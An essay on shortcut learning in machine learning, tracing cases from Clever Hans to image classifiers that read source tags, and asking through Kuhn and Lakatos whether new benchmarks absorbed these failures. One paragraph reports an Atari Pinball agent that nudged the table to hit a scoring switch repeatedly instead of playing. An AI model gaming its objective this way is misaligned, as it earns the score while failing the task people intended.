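# Shortcut learning and distribution shift: did machine learning absorb its anomalies into benchmarks?

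## Shortcuts, distribution shift and Kuhn's anomalies

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine learning models to rely on cues that work on the data at hand but fail when conditions change. A program that labels photographs may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. It can still score well on an ordinary test, because the test photographs also show cows on grass. Researchers have found such failures in image recognition, language processing, medical diagnosis and game playing.

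Researchers might begin to doubt their methods when their best-scoring models turn out not to have learned the intended task. According to one view, machine learning researchers instead absorbed these failures by turning them into new tests and working on them with existing methods, without revising the assumption that the failures challenged. This view draws on Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who held that scientists treat most clashes between theory and fact as routine problems, and that only a few shake a field's confidence. To judge whether absorption happened and whether it was a mistake, we first need to know what goes wrong when a model takes a shortcut.

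### Training, testing and benchmarks

Much of machine learning starts from labelled examples: photographs, say, each with the name of the object in it. Developers split the examples at random into a training set and a test set. A model is a function f that turns an input x into a predicted label, and a loss function L puts a price on each prediction, for instance 0 if it matches the true label y and 1 if it does not. The average price over the n training examples is the empirical risk:

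R̂(f) = (1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from all those the model could represent. But developers care about the true risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution the examples come from. *A Bayesian Perspective of Statistical Machine Learning for Big Data* (2018) explains that the true risk cannot be computed from a finite dataset, so the empirical risk serves as a surrogate.

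The test set shows how good the surrogate was. A random split makes the test examples independent of the training examples and gives both sets the same distribution, so a test of this sort is called an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". It can detect overfitting, in which a model has more or less memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, but it cannot detect a rule that exploits a regularity present in both sets.

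A benchmark is a shared dataset, task and score that researchers use to compare and rank models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes benchmarking as a variant of trial and error, in which practitioners try whatever models they like and evaluate them on held-out data. Most benchmarks keep one fixed split so that everyone competes on the same examples. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) accepts that rationale but points out that the comparison should be about performance on the underlying distribution, which a finite test set estimates with noise. For a model that labels 90% of 2,000 test images correctly, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, as large as many of the leads that researchers report. More test images would shrink that error, but they would not help if they came from the wrong distribution.

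A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given later. The later data are called out-of-distribution. A robustness benchmark measures performance under a chosen shift, such as blurred photographs or unfamiliar backgrounds.

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give a formal account of what a shift can expose. They distinguish the true distribution of observations from the distorted version that a dataset samples. A feature of the input is relevant to a task if people want the decision to rest on it. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Their running example is a model that classifies pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near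 water, so the correlation between background and label exists in the world. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the data was collected. Both kinds of correlation can lead to shortcuts. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the purpose of the task, not on the correlation's strength or any property of the feature alone. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the correlation between the bird's own features and the label would be spurious.

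Empirical risk minimisation does not rule out shortcuts. Training supplies images and labels but no definition of a waterbird, so the model can use any feature that lowers the average loss. Steinmann and colleagues list several conditions that make a shortcut more likely. The shortcut may be simpler to learn than the intended rule, or the relevant features may be noisier than the spurious ones. The model may also be large enough to memorise the few exceptions, such as a duck on a lawn, and classify everything else by its background.

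### Four kinds of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described failures from many areas as shortcut learning and sorted the rules a model might learn into nested groups. The widest group contains every possible rule, including many that do not fit the training data. The next contains the rules that solve the training set, some of which overfit and fail an i.i.d. test. A smaller group also passes the i.i.d. test and includes both the intended solution and the shortcuts. A shortcut does well on an i.i.d. test but fails under a distribution shift where the intended rule would still work.

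Their toy example asks a network to tell a star from a moon. Each image shows one shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The training set has 4,000 images, half of each kind, and the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left quarter, while the moons sit in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task. One goes by shape, one goes by location, and one counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. On an i.i.d. test, with the shapes in their usual quarters, each of the three scores 100%, and a million more test images of the same sort would not separate them. (A rule that answers "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel would be a non-solution: it answers "star" every time and is right half the time.)

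In a new test set of 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons, the shapes can appear anywhere on the canvas. A star falls in one of the "star" quarters about half the time, so the location rule gets roughly 500 stars and 500 moons right, or about 50%, which is no better than chance. The shape rule and the pixel-counting rule still score 100%. If the size of the shapes varies at random instead of their location, the location rule still works but the pixel-counting rule fails, so only the shape rule works under both changes.

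Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on the 4,000 images. The first was fully connected, so each pixel had its own connections to the next layer. It reached 100% on the training images and 51.0% on the images with random locations (1,020 correct out of 2,000). The second was convolutional, which means it slid the same small filters across the whole image. It then averaged the filters' responses over all positions, so its final decision could use almost no information about the shape's location. It scored 100% on both sets. The networks had the same training data and the same perfect training score, but they differed in inductive bias, the assumptions in a model's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method that make some rules easier to learn than others. The convolutional network's design made it ignore location before training began, which is possible only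 when somebody knows in advance what to ignore.

The example is extreme because shape and location coincide perfectly in the training images, so no learner could work out from them which rule people had in mind. Real datasets contain exceptions, but Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets of the same kind rarely remove the opportunity for a shortcut, since cows stand on grass in large samples as they do in small ones. They also observed that networks with shortcuts do generalise, but in unintended ways; some, for example, label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence. They therefore wanted out-of-distribution tests to become routine, and cited the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, who had called the i.i.d. assumption "the big lie in machine learning".

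### The horse Hans

Animal psychologists knew this problem long before anyone trained a neural network, most famously from the horse Clever Hans. Geirhos and colleagues recount another case, in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had appeared to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because they have poor colour vision.

In 1900 Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin began teaching his horse Hans the way schools then taught children, with a blackboard and spoken explanations. By 1904 Hans was world-famous, according to Vezzani's *The Elberfeld Horses* (2013). He tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, spelled words in a code of taps and seemed to understand German. A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to find out how Hans did it.

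*Clever Hans*, which Pfungst published in German in 1907, describes a test with two conditions. The questioner knew the answer in one, and nobody present knew it in the other. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
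|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 tests | 0% of 12 tests |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 tests | 3 of 31 tests |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 tests | 0 of 8 tests |

Pfungst alternated between cards the questioner had seen and cards he had not within a session. In one run, with von Osten asking, the horse tapped 14 times for a card showing 8 when von Osten had not seen it, and 8 times when he had. For a card showing 4, it tapped 8 times and then 4. Alternating the conditions ruled out fatigue and an unfamiliar setting as causes of the errors, and each series was long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Pfungst worked in a closed tent, recorded the results at once and counted every trial, including those that went against the trend.

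He then tested which sense Hans used to get the answers, starting with sight. Hans wore large blinders while the questioner stood beside him. When Hans could see the questioner, he was right in 89% of 56 tests, and when he could not, he was right in 6% of 35. A looser version of this control would have given the opposite result. With smaller blinders, which von Osten preferred, observers could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peeped, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such cases as ones in which the horse had seen nobody, and on that count Hans answered more than half of the questions correctly with no one in view.

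The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. People bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. None of them knew they were doing it. Pfungst and his colleagues used stopwatches to time the jerk and Hans's stopping, and found an average gap of 0.45 seconds over 127 measurements. The order of events was clear for two of the questioners but much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got better evidence by controlling his own movements. Hans failed when Pfungst deliberately held still, and Pfungst could get any number of taps he wanted by making the head movement on purpose.

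Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions a person only spoke inwardly, and he had experiments to support this. When he thought he had blocked the horse's hearing, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left a way for the sound to get through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers under both arrangements, even when he had not put the question to himself. Von Osten's near-perfect results reflected his own expectations, which he had conveyed to the horse through movements of his head.

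The commission announced on 9 December 1904 that Hans could not reason. The phrase "Clever Hans behaviour" now means giving right answers by reading an unintended cue. Vezzani credits Pfungst's discovery with changing how scientists run experiments in which the experimenter deals directly with a human or animal subject. The central control, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that the person asking the question should not know the answer.

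A later case showed that this control could not rule out cues from people other than the questioner. Karl Krall, a jeweller from Elberfeld who never accepted Pfungst's explanation, trained several more horses, and they were soon extracting roots. Krall turned down all three of Pfungst's requests to examine them. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck tried a version of the test, using cards he had not looked at, and reported that the horses passed. In 1913 a Danish conjurer, Faustinus Edelberg, found the likely reason. A groom was signalling to at least one of the horses with slight shakes of the head, sometimes from outside the stable, and the horse stopped answering correctly when it could not see him.

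### A source tag in the photographs

More than a century after Hans, a program that recognised horses turned out to have a similar weakness. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both had excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with categories such as person, train, car and horse.

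Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which pixels the classifiers relied on. The method works backwards from the model's output f(x) and gives each pixel p a relevance score Rₚ, so that the scores add up to the output: Σ Rₚ = f(x). On a heatmap, the neural network's scores lay on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's scores lay mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About one-fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and the tag was distinctive of horse pictures.

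Two interventions, which closely match Pfungst's, confirmed this interpretation. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture, which corresponds to the blinders, greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, which corresponds to the deliberate jerk of the head, changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The benchmark's own test could not have revealed the classifier's reliance on the tag, because the tag was as useful on the test pictures as on the training pictures. In an appendix to the preprint of the same paper (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the artefact went undetected for almost a decade while researchers used the dataset as a standard of comparison.

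The neural network had avoided this shortcut, so the dataset alone did not force every model to use it. But the network used a different shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found with a procedure they wrote to group thousands of heatmaps by similarity. It recognised some aeroplanes by the borders of the image. The software had padded pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was a uniform blue. The team had missed this when they earlier checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, where XAI stands for explainable AI, recreates the analysis of the horse pictures with newer tools.

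Game scores can mislead in the same way as accuracy. A network that played Atari Pinball better than people ignored the flippers. It nudged the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, so that the ball repeatedly ran over a scoring switch. This was excellent play by the measure the network was trained on, but the same nudging would soon have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

### Anomaly and crisis

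Kuhn called a result an anomaly if it conflicts with what the accepted framework, or "paradigm", leads researchers to expect. A high score on "horse" that comes from a tag on the photograph conflicts with what researchers ordinarily take a high score to mean. Whether machine learning has a paradigm is disputed, but Kuhn's account is still the natural place to start because it deals with what scientists do after they find an anomaly.

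In Kuhn's account, researchers in ordinary periods practise normal science, solving puzzles within a framework they take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn* likens them to people doing a crossword, who assume that a solution exists and that finding it depends on their own skill. Failure to solve a puzzle counts against the solver rather than the framework. Karl Popper, the philosopher most often contrasted with Kuhn, held that one reproducible anomaly was enough to reject a theory. Kuhn thought no science had ever worked that way.

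Kuhn gave his reason in the eighth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). No theory resolves all its problems, and the few that seemed to do so soon stopped producing research and became tools for engineers. Every puzzle of normal science can therefore also be seen as a counterinstance, a fact that counts against the theory. Copernicus saw counterinstances in the mismatch between Ptolemy's astronomy and the sky, which most of Ptolemy's successors had treated as a set of puzzles. Lavoisier saw a counterinstance where Priestley saw a problem that the old chemistry had already solved. Because the facts alone did not determine which were puzzles and which were counterinstances, Kuhn concluded that either no theory ever faces a counterinstance or every theory faces them all the time.

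Scientists are therefore usually right to carry on despite anomalies. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, its closest point to the earth. Some people proposed changing the inverse square law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply the theory had been wrong and that the theory itself could stand. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and physicists set that problem aside too. It disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Before these problems were solved, nothing obvious distinguished the anomaly that Newton's theory could explain from the one it could not. Kuhn remarked that a scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would seldom get significant work done.

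What, then, makes an anomaly more than a puzzle? Kuhn doubted that the question had a general answer, but his historical cases suggest four circumstances, of which several usually combine:

- The anomaly calls a fundamental generalisation into question, as the problem of ether drag did for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory.
- It blocks an application that people need. The errors of Ptolemaic astronomy mattered because of calendars and astrology.
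- Developments in normal science make it pressing. Chemists had long regarded the gain or loss of weight in reactions as a mere vexation, until new techniques for handling gases changed its status.
- It resists for a long time, as the remaining discrepancies in Ptolemy's system did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an anomaly may also reveal a flaw in equipment that most of a field uses, and normal science then has trouble continuing with confidence until somebody deals with the flaw. The i.i.d. test, which machine learning uses to measure its progress, is equipment of this kind. The source tag was a defect in one dataset, and anyone could crop it out. But cropping doesn't fix the broader problem that a model can score well on the test by using a rule that has nothing to do with horses.

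Kuhn used "crisis" to mean a widespread loss of confidence that a framework can deal with its anomalies. More and more of the field's leading researchers turn to the problem. Their first attempts follow the framework's rules closely. Later attempts bend the rules in different ways, each with partial success, until researchers no longer agree on what the framework is and begin to question even solutions that had seemed secure. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli told a friend, a few months before the new quantum mechanics arrived, that he wished he "had been a movie comedian". Kuhn allowed that such open admissions are rare and that a crisis can have its effects without them, so it is hard for an outsider to establish that a field never had one.

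For Kuhn, a crisis ends in one of three ways. Normal science may handle the problem after all. The problem may resist even radical new approaches, in which case scientists label it and leave it for a later generation with better tools. Or a new candidate for paradigm may emerge, and scientists fight over whether to accept it. Only the third outcome can lead them to reject the old paradigm, because Kuhn held that scientists never give up one paradigm without accepting another at the same time, and that to do so would be to leave science. So machine learning researchers did not necessarily do anything wrong by keeping their methods after they found shortcuts. Like the problem of the moon's perigee, shortcuts may have been something normal science could eventually handle, or researchers may have lacked a workable alternative.

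Kuhn offered no rule for telling justified patience from evasion, and his critic Imre Lakatos tried to supply one. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a research programme as a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust whenever a prediction fails. Such adjustments are legitimate, but Lakatos judged them by their results. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts some novel and unexpected fact and observation confirms some of those predictions. He called it degenerating if it does not meet both conditions. Newtonian astronomy was progressive when astronomers used it to predict the return of Halley's comet, whereas a programme that only explains away its failures afterwards is degenerating. The verdict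 is never final, since a degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos agreed with Kuhn to the extent that he recognised no falsification before a better theory emerges. One could take empirical risk minimisation as the hard core of machine learning, and its architectures, datasets and training tricks as the belt. A repair that helps only on the shift that prompted it would then be a sign of degeneration, while one that led researchers to expect success on untried shifts, and then delivered it, would be progress in Lakatos's sense.

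## The view that benchmarks absorbed the failures

When researchers report a high score on a benchmark, they usually take the score to show an ability. If a model does well on a dataset of horse pictures, they say that it recognises horses. The view that machine learning absorbed its anomalies is an argument about what happened to this assumption:

1. Shortcuts contradicted it. Models with excellent scores turned out not to have the ability that the scores seemed to show.
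2. Researchers usually responded with a new benchmark, on which the known shortcut no longer worked.
3. They approached the new benchmark as they had approached the old one. They trained models to minimise average error, ranked them by score and took a high score as proof of the ability, which they now called robustness.
4. The cause of the failures remained. The training examples and the loss function still did not specify which features a model should use, so a model could pass the new test with a new shortcut.
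5. Researchers had therefore absorbed the anomaly without resolving it.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Geirhos and colleagues wrote about shortcuts directly. Three more recent works apply Kuhn's ideas to benchmarking in general and help explain why researchers would respond to a failure with a benchmark, but none of them examines shortcuts.

### Absorption, solved puzzles and crisis

The conclusion only describes what researchers did, so one could accept all five steps and still think that they were right to carry on. Physicists carried on when Newton's theory gave the wrong speed for sound. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, experiments on heat done for a very different purpose eventually resolved the discrepancy. Anyone who thinks that a crisis was warranted must also show that shortcuts met conditions like those in Kuhn's historical cases, and that researchers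 had an alternative worth turning to.

The argument fails if the new benchmarks led to a real solution. Clairaut solved the problem of the moon's perigee by finding a specific error. A comparable solution to shortcuts would explain why a model picks one cue over another, well enough to predict a shortcut before a test exposed it. With such a solution, a method that raised scores on one robustness benchmark would also help under shifts that its developers had never tried. If researchers only absorbed the anomaly, we should see scores rise on each new benchmark and drop again on the next, while researchers go on treating a high score as sufficient evidence of an ability.

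We cannot tell which of these happened just from the fact that researchers built new benchmarks. They may not even have been practising normal science. Kuhn thought that scientists who face an anomaly they admit is fundamental often begin by isolating it and giving it structure. They push the ordinary rules harder than ever to see how far they work, and they look for ways to magnify the breakdown. Collecting photographs that defeat all the best models is much the same. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at what researchers conclude when models fail the new test and when models later begin to pass it.

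### A test to replace the test

The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which grouped the scattered failures under the name "shortcut learning", is the best single piece of evidence for the absorption view because it sought a better standard test in response to them. Geirhos and colleagues hoped that researchers would find a simple and effective out-of-distribution test to replace the i.i.d. test as the standard way of benchmarking models. They ended by calling for "a new standard paradigm of generalisation".

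"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives three criteria for a good out-of-distribution test. The test needs a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution. (A network trained on photographs and tested on white noise faces a shift, but no answer would be correct.) Most current models should also struggle with it, since researchers have limited time and many conceivable tests are uninteresting. This makes sense as advice about where to look for problems, but it also means that a test loses its value once models start to pass, whether they use the intended rule or another shortcut.

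Geirhos and colleagues listed eight encouraging examples of such tests. Several build on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ordinary test images, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that several of the best models consistently get wrong. ObjectNet, a separate collection, lets researchers distinguish the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint. In an example from language processing, the language model BERT had done well on a dataset of arguments partly by relying on cue words such as "not". When researchers made a version of the dataset without the known shortcuts, BERT's performance fell to chance. The list shows that new benchmarks were a common response, but not how common they were compared with other responses.

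The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, fits the argument more closely. Its designers wanted to avoid the shortcuts that the open-ended Turing test allowed. When modern language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more carefully and found more shortcuts than the designers had foreseen. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the challenge needed revising and that benchmarks must evolve along with models.

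However, in the same paper Geirhos and colleagues challenged the assumption that a good benchmark score shows the intended ability, which researchers are accused of leaving unquestioned. They warned that a dataset stops being useful once success on it no longer tracks the ability researchers care about. ImageNet was meant to measure object recognition, but networks seemed to do well on it mostly by counting patches of texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapted a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who in 1903 advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Under their rule, researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. One way to check is to give the task to a model that cannot use the intended features. If a program can answer questions about a film without seeing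 it, a good score on those questions does not show that a model understands films.

They also asked for research on the cause, because researchers did not understand well how the parts of a network's inductive bias combine to favour one rule over another. One lead was that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A modified loss can force the network to use all the available information, and changing the training images can make it rely less on texture. Anyone who followed this advice would be looking for the cause of the anomaly as well as absorbing it into a benchmark.

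The advice about testing was probably easier to follow. A researcher can download a test set and report a score the same day, whereas nobody knows in advance how to explain why networks prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues drew an analogy with schools. Multiple-choice exams reward rote learning and essay questions discourage it, so a teacher can change how students learn by changing the exam. This works because students know what kind of exam is coming and can prepare for it. A network trained on a fixed set of photographs can't adapt in this way, so a harder test changes what it learns only if researchers respond by training it differently. Their changes may help in general or only on that test.

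### How scores came to settle arguments

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace researchers' habit of responding to failures with benchmarks back to a funding crisis. They interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI research, studied archives and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

Until the 1980s, AI researchers had several rival theories of intelligence and no agreed way to choose between them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. These grants stopped after expert systems, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules, fell short of their publicity. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, and the most accurate would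 win the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods.

His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first competition in 1987. A statistical model narrowly beat a rule-based system, then won decisively the following year. According to John Makhoul, who helped to build the statistical model, linguists had earlier dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Everyone involved knew that transcription accuracy was a crude measure, but by using it researchers settled within two years a question they had failed to settle by argument.

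For some time accuracy was the most important measure, but not the only one. Papers often included learning curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data got credit for it. Theorists also cared about simplicity and computing time. Koch and Peterson think this variety ended after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Research on neural networks grew rapidly, while research on other methods stagnated. Larger networks and datasets kept producing higher scores, and technology companies had plenty of data and computing power. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. If a contribution counts only when it beats the best existing score, the safest choice for a researcher's career is to start from the best existing model and change it slightly.

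Koch and Peterson do not discuss shortcuts, but their account gives us a reason to expect the third step of the argument. Suppose somebody publishes a benchmark of blurred photographs. The easiest way to do well on it is to enlarge the model that leads on sharp photographs, or to add some blur to its training data. A researcher who wanted to replace empirical risk minimisation would need far more time and might get a worse score. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a retitled version of the study, describes the relation between benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis" in which large networks did best on benchmarks and their opacity made them harder to evaluate in any other way. This may overstate the difficulty of other kinds of evaluation. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the source tag in the horse pictures, which no benchmark score would have revealed, by examining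 what a classifier relied on.

The history gives less support to the view that a crisis was warranted. The closest comparison we have is the decades before benchmarking, when researchers argued a great deal about theory and made little progress that they agreed on. Koch and Peterson think the monoculture's success challenges the belief that science needs undirected basic research. They also think it is impossible to answer whether monocultures produce knowledge better or worse than basic science does.

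Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025) is closer to the language of the absorption view. Campolo turns Kuhn's "normal science" into a verb, "normalizing research", because conflict has been the usual state of AI and pacifying it takes continual work. Benchmarks help by letting researchers set theoretical disputes aside. Two researchers who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree about which model scored higher. Funders imposed the practice, but researchers came to like it. Campolo cites the linguist Mark Liberman, who observed that people who had objected to being ranked were soon testing their own models as often as they could. Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive".

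A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to its upper limit that further gains are very small. In Campolo's account, engineers then design a harder one with more "headroom", as the developers of the language benchmark GLUE did with SuperGLUE. The best models succeed one another in an orderly ranking, with no "rupture" between one benchmark and the next. Since everyone expects the next benchmark to work like the last, nobody has to reopen the theoretical disputes.

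Campolo offers this as a hypothesis for others to develop, and it needs an extra step before it applies to shortcuts. When a benchmark saturates, models have done about as well as the test allows, which the field counts as success. Discovering a shortcut shows that a success was not what it seemed. Researchers may respond to either with a harder benchmark, but they leave an anomaly behind only when they are responding to a shortcut. Campolo does not discuss shortcuts, and mentions only in passing whether results on one dataset transfer to others.

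### Ideas that had to wait

If researchers did absorb the failures into benchmarks, they may have lost useful ideas as a result. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Position*, using the concept of exaptation from evolutionary biology. Exaptation occurs when a trait that evolved for one function turns out to serve another. For example, bones that were part of the jaw in early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody preserves them while they look useless. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark-centred research imposes an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for such ideas to survive. They connect this to Kuhn's point that normal science sets aside anomalies which may later become central.

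People who depart from the dominant approach have to introduce their idea and make it competitive on existing benchmarks at the same time, while their rivals start with years of tuned settings, training recipes and computing infrastructure. Lotfi and colleagues give several historical examples. Around 2000, support vector machines, a simpler type of classifier, looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and researchers moved towards them. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences published in 1997, gained citations slowly for a decade and later powered voice assistants. Researchers had also tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s.

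By the same reasoning, a learning method that avoided shortcuts but began with a lower score might never get the attention it needed. The examples are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because they are all ideas that eventually succeeded. Benchmarks also helped some of them succeed, as AlexNet's victory did for neural networks. The delay also had other causes. Koch and Peterson attribute the unpopularity of neural networks in the early 2000s largely to the difficulty of training them on the computers of the time.

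Lotfi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that nobody can observe the innovations that researchers never pursued, and they compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also say that benchmarking was not a mistake. They worry mainly about the future, particularly about goals such as safety that have no agreed definition of success. They address distribution shift in one sentence, remarking that older vision benchmarks assumed particular labels, sensors and controlled conditions that later proved a poor match for robotics and the real world.

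### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Lotfi and colleagues also write that benchmark saturation is now the norm, and that researchers respond by creating new benchmarks rather than by questioning this way of evaluating models. Their main source, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion.

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature, removed those that did not meet their criteria, and filled some gaps with further searches. To be kept, a benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. The final set had 60 benchmarks, all text-based. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each one, including its age, its size and the scores of its top five models.

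They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest performance anyone has observed. To measure this, they compare the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the uncertainty of that gap, SE:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. The usual standard error of a score s on a test with n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results.

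This choice strongly affects S. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. With the square root of n, 100, SE is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and S is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000, SE is about 0.4 points, R is about 5 and S is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full n, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five saturation bands. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

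On the original settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7. Of these, 14 had an index of at least 0.9. That is a large share, but at just under half it is hardly "the norm". Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, though the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four benchmarks were private, too few for the comparison to show much. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because, in the formula, a larger n reduces the uncertainty and so raises R.

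These results fit Campolo's picture of a field that uses up its benchmarks quickly, but they do not show that models passed by taking shortcuts. Akhtar and colleagues stress that a benchmark may saturate because models have mastered the task, and their index cannot distinguish mastery from a shortcut that all the top models share. They did not measure how researchers respond to saturation, but they remark that in earlier work researchers often responded to a plateau by introducing new benchmarks and rarely analysed what had caused it. They advise designers to write larger and harder tests, report the uncertainty of scores, refresh the questions regularly and decide in advance when to retire a benchmark.

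## The view that benchmarks are how the field corrects itself

Akhtar and colleagues assume in their advice to designers that benchmarks are worth improving. Some researchers would go further and say that a new benchmark is the right response to a shortcut. Suppose somebody notices that a program fails to recognise cows on beaches. At first, nobody knows whether the failure affects one photograph in a thousand or one in three. With a test set of cows away from grass, researchers can measure the failure. They can also compare remedies, such as adding beach photographs to the training set or cutting the animals out of their backgrounds, on the same pictures. If a plausible remedy does nothing, everyone can see that the score hasn't changed.

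On this view, researchers who respond to a failure by creating a benchmark have begun to correct the failure. Kuhn's defence of patience with anomalies supports this view, because it implies that researchers can keep their methods while they work on the failure. But defenders still have to show that competing on benchmarks produces knowledge that holds outside them.

### Frictionless reproducibility

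In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the recent progress of AI more to three habits than to deep learning itself: researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in what he calls challenges, which are benchmarks with public leaderboards. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility" because a researcher can be running a modified version of another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

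He shows what each habit contributes by describing cases where it is missing. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge lack an agreed task, so nobody cares much about improving on anyone else's results. The Netflix Challenge of 2009 had data and a prize but no general sharing of code, so people could not build on one another's methods. In much clinical research the patient data are private, so teams cannot compare their methods on the same cases.

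A contest alone can also reward the wrong method. Donoho notes that a winning entry may be "a set of random tweaks with no rhyme or reason" that came first because of noise. Other researchers can discover this by re-running the code, changing it and seeing whether the gain persists. He calls this "community critical review", and it is the part of his account closest to self-correction.

The horse pictures suggest that such review can be slow to catch a shortcut, since the source tag went unnoticed for almost a decade in a public dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find it because the data were available, but entrants had no competitive reason to look for it, and one who cropped out the tag would probably have scored lower.

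Part of Donoho's account also counts against benchmarks. He thinks that other architectures, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's winning margin in 2012 and would have improved in the same way with the same investment. If so, because of a single contest, researchers spent a decade working on the more opaque method, the kind of loss that worries Lotfi and colleagues.

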